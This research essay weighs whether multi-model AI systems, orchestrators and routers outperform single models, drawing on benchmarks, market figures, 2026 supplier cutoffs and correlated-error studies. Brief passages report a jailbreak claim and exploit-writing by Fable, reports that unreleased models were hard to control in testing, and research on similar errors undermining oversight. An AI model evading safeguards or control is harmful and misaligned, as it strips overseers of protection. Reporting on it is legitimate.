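*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025), by Yubin Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT, reports the broadest controlled comparison of single agents and teams. The researchers tested a single agent and four kinds of team in 180 combinations of model, team and task, with the same tools and equal token budgets. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, teams with a central coordinator scored about 81% higher than the single agent. On a planning task in which every step depended on the last, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than the single agent, because the agents used part of their token budget on messages to each other and had less left for the problem.

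The same study found that teams added little, or did harm, once a single agent could already solve about 45% of a task. Fugu's workers are well above that level on most of the 11 benchmarks, so a team with equal resources might gain nothing on them. This is only a rough guide, because Kim and colleagues used older models, designed their teams by hand, and built most teams from one company's models. A trained orchestrator may waste less effort, and it can avoid the worst cases by sending a step-by-step task to one worker.

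Plain Fugu provides its own partial test, since it uses only one worker at a time and its running cost should be much closer to a single model's. It beat all three workers on seven of the 11 benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, where it led by two points. Extra attempts cannot explain those leads, though differences in testing conditions might. The costs are also not exactly equal, because each newly chosen worker has to read a transcript that another worker has already processed. Fugu-Ultra has its most valuable lead on SWE-Bench Pro, but plain Fugu lost badly there, so success on that benchmark depends on the version that uses more computing.

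A direct test would keep Fugu-Ultra's planning method but replace all its workers with copies of the one best at the task, with the same spending limit. If the copies did as well, the advantage would come from planning, repeated attempts and fresh transcripts, and Anthropic, Google or OpenAI could reproduce it with its own models. If the mixed team still did better, the other companies' models would be contributing something the best worker lacks. The test would also need to give one worker the whole budget without any plan, since a single long attempt may beat both teams.

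## What products and market data show

Customers have been buying mixed systems without waiting for an equal-budget test. Their choices reflect price, speed and convenience as well as the quality of the answers.

### Who delegates to whom

Perplexity, a company best known for its AI search engine, launched an agent product called Computer in February 2026. A customer describes a result, such as a week in Japan with flights under $1,200, and Computer splits up the job and works on it in the background. It had 19 models at launch. VentureBeat listed the main assignments:

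| Job | Model | Maker |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, delegating and programming | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic |
| In-depth research | Gemini | Google |
| Images | Nano Banana | Google |
| Video | Veo 3.1 | Google |
| Quick, simple tasks | Grok | xAI |
| Recall from long texts, broad web search | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI |

In Computer, Claude, one of the strongest models then on sale, directs models from its maker's main rivals. Much of Computer's general ability may therefore come from Claude itself. Uno-Orchestra instead uses a small model to direct larger ones.

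The table is also weak evidence that the work needs several companies. Google makes three of the six entries and sells general-purpose models that can program, search and answer quickly. Google could fill every row itself, though perhaps with worse results in some.

Perplexity changes which models its system uses as they improve, and users can choose which model does each part of a job. A version for businesses has 20 models and, according to CIO Dive, uses both Claude and OpenAI's Codex for programming. In an interview for *After months of quiet, Perplexity’s CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment* (Goldman, 2026), chief executive Aravind Srinivas called the orchestration "the product" and the model "a tool," and compared the system to a team of people with different strengths.

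Programming tools mostly route requests and leave the planning to the model they pick. The code editor Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot both have an "Auto" mode that selects a model for the user. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that Cursor charges a fixed price in this mode and keeps any savings. The few developers he asked about Copilot's version had little good to say about it.

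Other companies sell the routing separately. Factory's router picks one model for a whole programming session. The router from Not Diamond uses the request and the conversation history to predict the best model for each step, so it can switch models in the middle of a job. Almost no published router tests allow this. Weave works inside Claude Code and Codex, the programming agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. It leaves hard requests with the leading models and sends easy ones to open-weight models. A developer using either agent may therefore be using models from several companies.

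Large technology firms also put outside models in their own assistants:

- Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, announced in September 2025 that customers of its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, could use Claude for research reports and for building their own agents.
- Amazon introduced its Alexa+ assistant in February 2025 with software that chooses between Amazon's Nova models and Claude.
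- Apple has let Siri pass questions to ChatGPT, with the user's permission, since December 2024. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's own models would be based on Gemini.
- Meta is reportedly developing a router called Switchboard, which it may use to cut its own AI costs, according to Mills (2026), in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs*.

All four companies train their own models but also buy or use other companies' models. Apple's agreement with Google, however, points towards concentration. If Apple builds its models on Gemini, Google's work replaces Apple's and there are fewer independent models, although customers still see only Apple's name.

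The laboratories with the strongest models behave differently. VentureBeat notes that ChatGPT and Codex, Claude Code and Cowork, and Google's Gemini products are all built on the assumption that one family of models can handle everything a user needs. Product design alone doesn't show why. A leading laboratory may gain little from rivals' models, or it may prefer giving a slightly worse answer to paying a competitor and sending it customers' requests.

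GPT-5's router is an example of routing between models owned by one company. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT decided for each message whether to use a fast model or a slower one that reasons at length. OpenAI trained the router partly on users' behaviour, such as when they switched models. The router broke down on the first day, which made GPT-5 seem less capable than it was. OpenAI soon let paying users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking". In December 2025 it ended automatic switching for users of the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. They then got the fast model unless they asked for reasoning.

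OpenAI controlled both models but still withdrew the router from most of its users. One difficulty is that routing can raise costs as well as lower them, because people who had always used the fast default now sometimes got a slow and expensive answer. Mills reports that by August 2026 the leading laboratories were letting users choose a model or a level of intelligence from a menu.

### Counting models and counting companies

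In January 2025, two models handled more than 90% of tasks for Perplexity's business customers. By December 2025, no single model handled more than 25%. Perplexity executives presented these figures at a press briefing that VentureBeat attended, and argued that models are "specializing" rather than becoming interchangeable. One executive praised Claude Opus 4.6's programming but called it a terrible writer.

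If no model has more than a quarter of the work, at least four models must share it, but one laboratory may supply several of them. Two versions of Claude and two of GPT, each with a quarter of the tasks, would fit the December figure even though only two companies supplied them. Laboratories also released a leading model every 17.5 days on average in 2025, so customers who moved to new versions at different speeds would spread their work across more models without changing suppliers.

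Perplexity's executives attributed part of the change to the company's improved routing, so the figures partly reflect its software rather than its customers' preferences. Perplexity also sells orchestration, so it benefits from the claim that models specialise. The claim has some independent support, since LLMRouterBench found large differences between leading models on software repairs and factual questions.

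Srinivas told Goldman that more than half of Perplexity's business users pick several models within one working day. This is better evidence of deliberate choice. But Perplexity attracts people who want several models, because anyone content with Claude or ChatGPT alone can subscribe to it directly.

A survey of technology chiefs at very large companies avoids that problem by counting families of models instead of versions. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from the venture capital firm a16z, reports that 81% of the companies used three or more families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. However, the figure includes models that a company was only testing, so one team's trial of Gemini would count. A company could also use Claude for programming, GPT for customer service and Gemini for office work without passing a task from one to another. The firm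 also has a stake in the result because it invested in the marketplace OpenRouter.

The same survey contains evidence of market concentration. TechRadar's *OpenAI models are the favorites for enterprise users right now* reports that 78% of the surveyed companies ran OpenAI's models in production. According to a16z, the cost of switching suppliers was rising, which favoured laboratories that had won customers early. Many companies evidently use one main supplier and a few others.

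### What OpenRouter's ranking measures

OpenRouter is the largest marketplace for models. Developers connect their program to it once and can then call any model on its list, by name or through an automatic router. OpenRouter (2026) reported in August that it handled more than 10 trillion tokens a day from over 400 models, for more than 10 million developers and companies. In May it had 8 million users, according to Mills. Its founders started it in 2023 because they believed that "intelligence will be multi-model", with no single model being best at every task.

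The payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter in August 2026. Neither company disclosed the price. The main estimates ranged from over $7 billion, in Sun, Mascarenhas and Smith's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026), to more than $8 billion, from Mills. The New York Times put it at $7.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter in reported $7.5B deal* (2026). Stripe Japan announced in November that the sale had closed (*Stripe、OpenRouter の買収を完了*, 2026). The price shows that one well-informed buyer expects businesses to keep using many models. Stripe is betting on demand for choice and cost control, which could be strong even if one model were the best at everything.

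OpenRouter publishes a ranking of the models its customers use. In late August 2026, Mills found that the top five were all open models. OpenAI and Google had one model each in the top ten, and Anthropic had none.

Anthropic's absence from the ranking is weak evidence about Claude's quality. OpenRouter explains that the ranking counts tokens, not users or money, and that models differ in how many tokens they produce for the same work. A company that wants only Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic, and that use doesn't appear in the ranking. OpenRouter's customers are more likely than most to compare models, watch prices or need an open-weight model, so their choices don't represent the whole market. Tunguz, an investor who follows the OpenRouter data, notes that open models still account for only a fraction of all AI use.

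The ranking's history is more informative than its current order because it compares the same marketplace at different times. Early leads have not lasted on OpenRouter, where developers can switch models by changing one line of code. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, accounted for nearly 80% of open-model use there in early 2025 and about 40% by the end of the year (Tunguz, 2025). MiniMax and Moonshot's Kimi then gained ground, followed by newer models from Alibaba, Tencent and others.

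Price explains only part of developers' choice of model. Tunguz found that even very large price differences did not move all demand to cheaper models, and that makers of closed models could still charge more for work that customers considered critical. In November 2025, programming made up 60% of Anthropic model use on OpenRouter. Developers were willing to pay Anthropic's prices for programming in particular, which fits Perplexity's account of specialisation better than the token ranking does.

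### Intelligence saturation and the saving from routing

Companies turned to routers in 2026 mostly to reduce their AI bills. A programming agent can run up a large bill because it may work for hours and call a leading model repeatedly. In *Why every company wants an AI model router right now* (Goldman, 2026), companies report that routing cuts the cost of running models by double-digit percentages, in some cases by as much as 30%.

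Chris Clark, a founder of OpenRouter, explained to Goldman why such savings are possible. A task is *intelligence-saturated* when a stronger model no longer improves the result. Sorting invoices by country is probably saturated, while finding a fault in a large program may not be. A company can test this by switching its agent to a new leading model when one comes out and checking whether the work improves. If it doesn't, the older model is good enough, and a cheaper one may be too. Tomás Hernando Kofman, the chief executive of Not Diamond, says most companies skip this test and use the most powerful model for everything.

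Saturation can make one model look unpopular even if it is the best at every task. Suppose a company has 100 jobs. Model A does all of them correctly at $1 each. Model B costs 5 cents a job and can do only 70 of them. A perfect router sends those 70 to B and the other 30 to A:

70 × $0.05 + 30 × $1 = $33.50

The company spends $33.50 instead of the $100 it would have spent on A alone. Model B now handles 70% of the jobs, though it never does better than A, and A's developer still receives $30, or about 90% of the money. A cheap model can therefore lead a ranking by tokens while the developer of a more expensive one earns most of the revenue. Spreading work across models to save money is consistent with one model being the best.

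Actual savings are smaller than in this example. If a company moves a share s of its spending to a model that is g times cheaper per token, and that model needs t times as many tokens to finish the same work, then:

saving = s × (1 − t/g)

Matan Grinberg, the chief executive of Factory, guessed in an interview with Gergely that open models are good enough for about 60% of programming work, measured by spending. Gergely estimates that a leading model costs 10 to 20 times as much as a cheap, average one. With s = 0.6, g = 10 and t = 1, the saving would be 54%. Factory claims a saving of 20% to 25%, and Not Diamond claims around 30%.

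Several things could explain the difference. Kofman warns that small models can take longer to do the same work, and if the cheaper model needs three times as many tokens, the saving falls to 42%. Routers also cost money to run and must leave a margin for error. Grinberg's 60% may be too high. These figures come from sellers and don't include a measure of whether the quality of the work held steady. In LLMRouterBench, OpenRouter's automatic router, which uses Not Diamond's technology, was cheaper than GPT-5 but much less accurate.

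Falling prices change the calculation from month to month. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. This 750-fold drop is far more than the average rate would produce, so costs for other tasks have probably fallen more slowly.

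Suppose only the newest model can do a certain job this year, at a cost of $10. If prices fall at Epoch AI's average rate, a cheaper model will do the job equally well for 77 cents next year and 6 cents the year after. A company that would otherwise keep paying $10 for the newest model can save $9.23 per job by switching after one year, but only 71 cents more by switching again a year later. Most of the savings come from noticing that a cheaper model can do the job and switching once. Choosing carefully among cheap models after that saves very little per job.

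The routers' business therefore depends on a steady supply of tasks that were recently too hard for cheap models. Agents provide such tasks because companies keep giving them longer and harder work. Competition also reduces the saving, since each price cut by a leading laboratory narrows the gap between its models and cheaper ones. Mills reports that average token prices fell sharply after a peak in mid-May 2026, as the leading laboratories cut prices to win back customers.

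None of this requires rival companies, because a laboratory that sells a cheap model alongside its best one can offer much of the saving itself, as OpenAI tried to do inside ChatGPT. An intermediary has to offer more, such as a lower price than any one laboratory's cheap model or a way to keep working if a supplier restricts access. Some customers also have a reason unrelated to answer quality, which is that they want to keep their own knowledge away from the large laboratories. Mills describes companies that prefer to run models they control for this reason.

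### Direct use and laboratory revenue

The bills that drive demand for routers are also evidence of how much work goes directly to one laboratory. Clark traces the growth in this demand to products such as Claude Code, which Anthropic released in 2025. Companies adopted these agents without budgets and looked for a router when the invoices arrived. In most cases, the router reduces their dependence on one or two laboratories but does not end it.

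An older survey found a similar preference for the newest models. In mid-2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures, a backer of Anthropic, reported that 66% of developers had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. PYMNTS's *The AI Model Most Favored by Enterprises Is Not What You Think* quotes Menlo's conclusion that builders "consistently choose frontier models over cheaper, faster alternatives". The later a16z survey found the same pattern among Anthropic's customers, 75% of whom were using Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, its most advanced models at the time. OpenAI's customers were more likely to stay with older models that worked well enough. Both surveys predate the bills of 2026, which may have made buyers more careful.

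Revenue shows concentration most clearly. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). This twelvefold increase came in a year when companies were rushing to buy routers. Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, but the filing does not show whether routing contributed to the slowdown.

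The intermediaries are much smaller. Enterprise DNA's *Perplexity's agentic pivot triples revenue in under a year* puts Perplexity's annualized revenue at $750 million in August 2026, up from $232 million at the end of 2025, and attributes most of the increase to Computer. The figure is second-hand, but if it is roughly right, Perplexity's revenue is about 1% of Anthropic's.

At ten trillion tokens a day, OpenRouter handles about 920 trillion in a quarter. If customers paid an average of $1 per million tokens, a price assumed only for illustration, they would spend $920 million, or about 5% of Anthropic's revenue for the quarter. At $3 per million, it would be 16%. Both totals include spending on more than 400 models from all their makers.

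However, laboratory revenue does not separate direct use from use through an intermediary. When Computer uses Claude to plan a job, Perplexity pays Anthropic, and Anthropic's revenue includes that payment as well as subscriptions to Claude Code. Even if every product combined models from several companies, most of the money could still go to the laboratory whose model does the planning or the hardest steps. Grinberg told Mills that routing platforms can help the laboratories by bringing their models more users and more work.

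The laboratories therefore both supply the intermediaries and compete with them. VentureBeat points out that model makers could restrict access or give competing platforms worse service. Srinivas told Goldman that this did not worry him. He said that Anthropic and Google had sent congratulations on the launch of Computer, and that Perplexity would adapt if a supplier cut off access.

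## What happened when suppliers withdrew access

Srinivas's confidence that Perplexity could adapt is justified only if other models can take over a lost model's work. Since mid-2025, several companies have lost access to models, some without warning, and have had to find out whether others could replace them. The largest loss came from a government order that the supplier opposed.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

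On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the new model scored 10 to 20 points higher than its predecessor.

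Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. The letter required a licence before Anthropic could export or transfer either model, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer. Its other models stayed on sale, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

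An administration official gave the government's reasons in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 12 June: another company had claimed that it could jailbreak Mythos, or get around its safeguards, and the administration had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is correct, the order removed a model from the market for something its competitors' models could also do.

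In a second letter, dated 26 June, the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to a list of approved organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned to general sale the next day, after about 18 days off the market.

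By the time customers regained access, Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the technique described in the Amazon report. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Fable's software passes a blocked request to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and notifies the user.

The government can also repeat the order. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose restrictions if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the Commerce Department regularly sends private letters of this kind to chip exporters about particular buyers in China, but had never used one this broadly. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told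 Congress that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. An intermediary therefore can't expect a public consultation or a notice period before another such order.

### What Fable's users switched to

The nearest substitute came from Anthropic. 9to5Mac reported that new sessions in Claude products would run on the user's default model or Opus 4.8, while open Fable sessions would end with an error. Programs that called Fable directly also got an error until a developer chose another model. The Next Web reported that some developers went back to GPT-5.5 instead.

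A router with a fallback rule could have made that change automatically. Florian Douetteau, chief executive of the software company Dataiku, told Goldman about a technology chief who learned late on a Friday that a model behind a critical process might be gone on Monday. He said the episode had led customers around the world to reconsider depending on one supplier.

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026) used OpenRouter's traffic to estimate who gained share. Anthropic's share of tokens was 19.1% in the week before Fable's release, 20.7% in the week of the release and the ban, and 17.6% in the last full week of the ban. Over the same period, the share of GLM, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Zhipu, rose from zero to 6.7%. The article concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost.

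The daily figures only weakly support that conclusion. GLM-5.1 was already available when Fable went offline, but its traffic was lower than usual that weekend and on the Monday. It jumped on 16 June, when Zhipu announced GLM-5.2. A popular new release would produce that pattern even if nobody had been looking to replace Fable. Anthropic's weekly traffic was also higher at the end of June (about 5.6 trillion tokens) than before Fable existed (about 4.6 trillion). Most of its customers on OpenRouter seem to have kept using its other models.

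These customers could fall back on another model from the same laboratory. That would not have helped in an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department. Anthropic had refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and in February 2026 the department designated the company a "supply-chain risk". According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, the designation stopped the department and its partners from using Anthropic's products, and it was still in force in mid-June. A contractor in that position has to remove every Claude model from its pool and needs another company's model to take over.

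### Laboratories that cut off rivals

Suppliers have also withdrawn models for commercial reasons. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude, with less than five days' notice. Windsurf makes a programming tool. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the company, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, as the website The State of AI recounts. Windsurf's users could still connect their own Anthropic accounts, and the company offered them Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a discount. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Windsurf regained access in July, after the coding company Cognition bought it.

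That summer Anthropic also revoked OpenAI's own access to Claude, in a dispute over benchmarking. In January 2026 it cut off engineers at Elon Musk's laboratory xAI, who had been using Claude through the code editor Cursor. A co-founder of xAI told staff that the models had stopped responding and that the team would be less productive for a while. Gergely notes that leading laboratories commonly bar each other from using their models. The xAI case shows that a supplier can exclude one customer of an intermediary while still serving the rest.

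Cursor was next to lose access. SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, bought Cursor in 2026, and on 28 August OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. Until then, Cursor could keep using the OpenAI models it had but would get no new ones. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner.

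Cursor was well placed to absorb the loss. According to Inzonex's *OpenAI cuts off Cursor after the SpaceX acquisition*, its chief executive said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of users' traffic, though he had good reason to play down the loss. Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. It had treated Windsurf very differently a year earlier, and IDC (2026) suggests that the change may be because Anthropic was renting computing capacity from SpaceX in 2026. By early December, OpenAI had reversed its decision. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a new agreement keeps OpenAI's models in the product, now called Grok Build.

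Windsurf and Cursor both had trouble with access to models when a laboratory bought them or tried to. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had been willing to supply them, even though both laboratories sold their own programming agents. An intermediary's access to rival models may therefore depend on whether it stays independent or its owner has something the suppliers need.

### Contract terms, regional limits and unreleased models

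OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have standing terms that forbid customers to use their models' output to develop competing models. These terms are mainly aimed at distillation, which means training a new model to imitate an existing one's answers. OpenAI says Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. It also says xAI's own terms are similar.

It is unclear how far these terms apply to orchestration. Sakana AI trained Fugu on records of which worker model answered which question correctly, and it sells Fugu as an alternative to the leading laboratories' models. This was not distillation in the usual sense, because Fugu learned which model to send a question to rather than how to answer it. But Anthropic's commercial terms also prohibit using its services to build a competing product, and a supplier could try to use a similar clause to stop selling to an orchestrator.

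Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sells its models in China. Since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused to sell to companies that are more than half owned by firms from countries it does not serve, wherever those companies operate. Two intermediaries in the same Singapore office building could therefore have access to different models because of who owns them.

An orchestrator also can't use a model that isn't for sale. When Sakana AI launched Fugu in June, it said Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, an earlier model for selected partners, were not in the pool because they weren't publicly available. Fable has been on general sale since July, but Sakana AI left it out of Fugu Ultra v2 in September, so the export controls can't be the whole explanation. Price, contract terms or a wish to advertise a win over Fable could each have contributed.

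The gap between the models laboratories have and the ones they sell may now be large. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones. These models had been hard to control in internal tests, and staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. Six days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

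This weakens one argument for mixed systems, that an intermediary can stay slightly ahead of every laboratory by buying from all of them. If the laboratories keep their newest models to themselves, an intermediary can buy only older ones, while a laboratory can combine its unreleased model with anything its rivals will sell it. The best mixed system an outsider can build may then be worse than a single model inside Anthropic or OpenAI. At least two companies are in this position, though, so the reports are not evidence of a single winner.

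### How much ability is left

Sakana AI presented Fugu as protection against losing access to models such as Fable. The company wrote that Fugu's pool is "entirely swappable" and that Fugu "dynamically routes around the disruption" if one provider restricts access. Fugu went on sale ten days after the export order and had never used Fable, so its continued operation in June doesn't show how it copes with losing a model.

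The table gives a rough estimate based on the published scores of Fugu's three best-known workers. It shows the average score across the 11 benchmarks in Sakana AI's June comparison if a customer always used the best remaining worker for each benchmark. It also shows the best remaining score on SWE-Bench Pro, the software repair test.

| Workers withdrawn | Average of 11 benchmarks | SWE-Bench Pro |
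|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8 | 69.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.5 | 69.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4 | 69.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.4 | 58.6 |
| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 67.5 | 54.2 |

Losing any one worker model lowers the average score by less than 1.5 points, which supports Sakana AI's claim. But losing Opus lowers the software repair score by more than ten points while science scores stay the same, and a company that bought the system to fix software would mainly notice the drop. Losing both Opus and GPT-5.5 lowers the average by 5.3 points, almost twice the sum of the two separate losses, because either model can do some of the other's work when only one is missing.

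These figures describe a fixed rule for choosing workers, and Fugu-Ultra may recover some of the loss by having the remaining models cooperate. Sakana AI could test this by removing Opus from the pool and repeating the benchmarks. The three workers were also fairly evenly matched, so a pool that relied on a model as far ahead as Fable was in June would lose more.

OpenRouter tested whether cheaper models could replace a leading model that was no longer available. Its Fusion tool sends a request to several models at once and merges their answers. On 100 research tasks, Fable 5 alone scored 65.3%, and Fable with GPT-5.5 scored 69%. A low-cost group of Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro came within one point of Fable alone, according to *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model*. However, OpenRouter was testing its own product, and research divides easily among several models. Fable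 may be harder to replace for programming, since early users of Fugu generally preferred Fable's work, though The Decoder reports that they rated Fugu well for reviewing code.

### Suppliers under the same government

A pool protects best against losses that happen separately. Suppose a system has three suppliers, each with a chance p of withdrawing in a given year for its own reasons, and there is also a chance c of a single event that removes all three. The chance of losing everything is:

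P(all lost) = c + (1 − c) · p³

If p is 5% and c is zero, the chance is about 1 in 8,000. If c is 1%, the chance rises to about 1 in 100, and adding a fourth supplier exposed to the same event would hardly lower it.

For several days from 26 June 2026, most intermediaries could not buy the newest model from either Fable's developer or OpenAI. Fable was still off the market that day when OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6, at first for only about 20 companies that the government had approved, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports. OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request. A White House official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide for themselves when to release a model. General release followed on 9 July.

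The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make Fugu's three best-known workers. Sakana AI is Japanese, and the June order applied to all foreign persons. A similar order covering Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini would have cut Sakana AI off from all three at once, leaving its customers in Tokyo little better off than if they had bought from one laboratory. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch", according to Sobhan.

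Open-weight models are the main protection against a supplier withdrawing access, because nobody can recall a copy that a company has already downloaded. *Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that open-weight programming models from Zhipu, Moonshot and the Canadian company Cohere were available as fallbacks within a week of the order, although two of the releases were under way before it. GLM-5.2 cost a tenth as much as Fable per token. It also used about 42,000 tokens, compared with 16,000 for GPT-5.5, so the saving on a finished job was smaller than the difference in price per token.

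The strongest of these models in early December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public on 4 November. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) places it first among open-weight models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best models that laboratories sell, and further behind those they keep unreleased. Kimi would also be an imperfect replacement for Mythos because Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from its training data. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, and people who defend computer systems need many of the same skills.

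Running a very large model also takes expensive hardware. A company without its own has to rent it from a cloud provider, which can also refuse service. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, its customers could keep using the models they had downloaded, but those would fall behind newer models sold elsewhere.

How much that matters depends on the work. Gizmodo observes that most companies need AI for everyday operations. Models are probably already good enough at many of these that a more capable one wouldn't do them better. But a team that had moved its hardest programming to Fable during the three days it was on sale had no equally capable model to switch to at any price.

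## Experiments on how groups of different models behave

Using models from several rival companies protects a customer against losing one supplier, but it protects against mistakes only if the models make different ones.

Suppose three models each answer 20% of questions wrongly, and a system takes the answer that most of them give. If the mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong when two of the models err or all three do:

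3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

If three models are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, taking a majority vote lowers the error rate to 10.4%. If they always make the same mistakes, the rate stays at 20%, and the customer pays for three models to get the accuracy of one. The 10.4% figure also requires that models that are wrong give the same wrong answer. If they give different ones, the vote splits, and an orchestrator at least has a sign that something is wrong.

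### Shared mistakes across companies

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of models' wrong answers. On a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models had each answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

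Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers slightly more often than models from different companies, by about two percentage points on the Stanford data and seven on the other dataset. On the Stanford data, accuracy had a larger effect than company. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their expected agreement on wrong answers rose from 60% to about 74%. Two strong models from rival companies therefore tended to agree on wrong answers more often than two average models from the same company.

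Shared errors do not prove that strong models reason similarly. Strong models get the easy questions right, so the questions that two of them both get wrong may be those with an especially plausible wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

High accuracy can also make models look similar by chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. A fairer measure counts only the agreement beyond that:

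k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models match on 91% of questions, k is 0.5. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as disagreement and using the probability each model gives to each option. They too found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

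Different models also make similar errors when forecasting events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The errors of human forecasters typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3. Surprising events alone don't explain the difference, because they surprise human forecasters too.

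*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), the most recent study of a large pool, tested 67 models from 21 companies, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), every model failed, so no router or vote that returns one of the models' own answers could score above 94.8% on that test. Estimating this rate from how often pairs of models fail together gave only 2.3%, so comparing models two at a time understates how often the whole pool fails. Because 17 problems is a small number, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

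An orchestrator can sometimes get past this limit, as Fugu-Ultra did with the question about a computer game.

In a smaller pool of 15 models, Chen found that errors correlated at 0.53 within a company and 0.46 across companies on a mixture of tests, and at 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder one. Using a model from a second company therefore made the errors only slightly more independent than using a second model from the same company. These figures are compatible with the router tests, in which models complemented each other. Even at a correlation of 0.46, one model is right and another wrong on many questions, and a perfect router would have gained 4.4 points on the mixed tests and 12 on the harder one.

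A lower correlation may also be worth less than it sounds. If two models accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept it is:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each have a 20% error rate, lowering the correlation between their errors (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the chance that both are wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. With ρ still at 0.36, a modest cut in one model's error rate, from 20% to 15%, has about the same effect, reducing the chance to 8.1%.

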